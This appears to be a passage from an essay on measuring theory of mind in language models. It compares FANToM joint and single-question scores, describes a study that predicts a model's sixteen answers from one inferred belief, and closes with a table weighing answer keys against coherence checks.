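Every model improved, so part of the difficulty was probably keeping track of who heard what. Most definitions of theory of mind include this, but it is also ordinary record-keeping. The 51% improvement over o1 in the paper's abstract is relative to o1's score without notes, and the absolute gain is 21 percentage points. The scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 53, so the gain is about 11 facts. R1 scored 38% in the other study, which is another reason not to give too much weight to ten-point differences.

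*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* suggests that models trained to reason before answering stand out on *FANToM* because joint scoring exposes the inconsistency of other models. The figures it relies on, from Kim and colleagues, don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did slightly better than the reasoning model R1 when prompted to reason, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored at most 2%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, o3-mini answered 86% of questions correctly on ToMi, a benchmark based on the Sally-Anne test, so a good score on single false-belief questions evidently doesn't guarantee a good joint score.

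Scores on single questions are easy to confuse with joint scores. On *FANToM*, people's joint score is 87.5%, and their averages on single question types are above 90%. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, with help in tracking the state of each situation, answered 80.0% of single *FANToM* questions correctly. It compares this with the 87.5%, which it wrongly describes as the human average per question, and adds that people do worse on the joint score.

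The newest *FANToM* results, which Chung and colleagues published in October 2026, are also for single questions. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72.2%, and GPT-3.5 from November 2023 scored 77.6%. The higher score is not good evidence that GPT-3.5 understands conversations better, because its June 2023 version answered all the questions about a fact correctly for only 3.7% of facts, even when it reasoned first. There seem to be no published joint scores for the leading models of late 2026.

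### One belief behind sixteen answers

The checks so far look for conflicts between particular answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) instead examines whether a single number can predict all of a model's answers about a case. The number is the model's degree of belief in a claim, such as that a certain patient has chronic kidney disease.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a kidney test, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, a model responded to 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision, often with instructions about how to make it. These three instructions, for example, should all lead to the same decision:

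- Recommend the test if the chance of disease is above 33%.
- Treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test.
- Take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision depends on the hidden belief *z* in a simple way:

log-odds of "yes" to prompt *j* = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of *z*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). αⱼ measures how readily the model answers "yes" to prompt *j*, and βⱼ, which must be positive, measures how strongly its answer depends on the belief. They estimated these numbers from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

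For the most capable models, the method correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using a model's stated probability worked over 90% as well as using a belief inferred from many answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some required better odds when the researchers presented a decision as a bet.

This is the best evidence so far that capable models can be coherent over a range of questions. It also handles noise sensibly, by treating each answer as an imperfect measurement of the belief and not counting every conflict as a failure. Hugo would get no credit, because if he gave every patient the same answer, there would be nothing to rank. Iris would do very well, because a doctor who thought all the healthy patients were ill and all the ill ones healthy would give very predictable answers.

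A model could also be predictable because its rule is simple, such as judging every patient by age alone. Fluri and colleagues suspected something similar when GPT-3.5 made clearly paradoxical bail decisions for only 5% of suspects. Each case consisted of just a few facts, which probably kept the rate low. Werewolf transcripts contain much more information, so this explanation is less likely there.

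The study concerns what models themselves believe, while theory of mind is about the beliefs they attribute to others. A model might have a consistent belief about where the laptop is and still be confused about where Olivia thinks it is. Werewolf comes closest to testing theory of mind, because the model has to judge from what players say whether one of them is hiding something. But a player's role is a fact about the player, and the prompts didn't ask what anybody believed.

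The method could carry over even though the result doesn't. Researchers could describe Olivia's morning to a model and ask it 16 questions about where she would look, what she would tell a colleague, how much she would bet and whether an empty desk would surprise her. They could then test whether one number, the strength of belief that the model attributes to Olivia, predicts all 16 answers. They would also need stories in which her belief differs from the model's, since otherwise the number might reflect the model's own belief.

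Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about each case several times and state a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had written. Anyone who repeats the GPT-4o study with a reasoning model should therefore ask related questions both in separate chats and after a shared piece of reasoning.

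### The trade-off

For a story like the one about Maya's passport, researchers can both use an answer key and check for coherence. They have to choose between them mainly when a key is doubtful or expensive. The table compares the two standards.

| | Comparing answers with a key | Comparing answers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Somebody has to settle and check the answer to every item. | No key, but each situation needs several carefully matched questions, and some methods need word probabilities. |
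| Bias | Favors respondents who think like the people behind the key. | Favors simple, rigid rules, and can penalize honest doubt when the model has to choose. |
| What a pass shows | The model gives the keyed answers to questions of this kind, perhaps by a shortcut. | The answers fit together. They may all be wrong, like Iris's, or ignore the person, like Hugo's. |
| What a failure shows | Either the model or the key is wrong. | At least one answer is wrong, if a right answer exists and the questions really match. It doesn't show which. |
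| Ease of gaming | Easy once the items and answers are in the training text. | Hard to pass by memorizing a key, but easy to train for, and constant answers pass some checks. |
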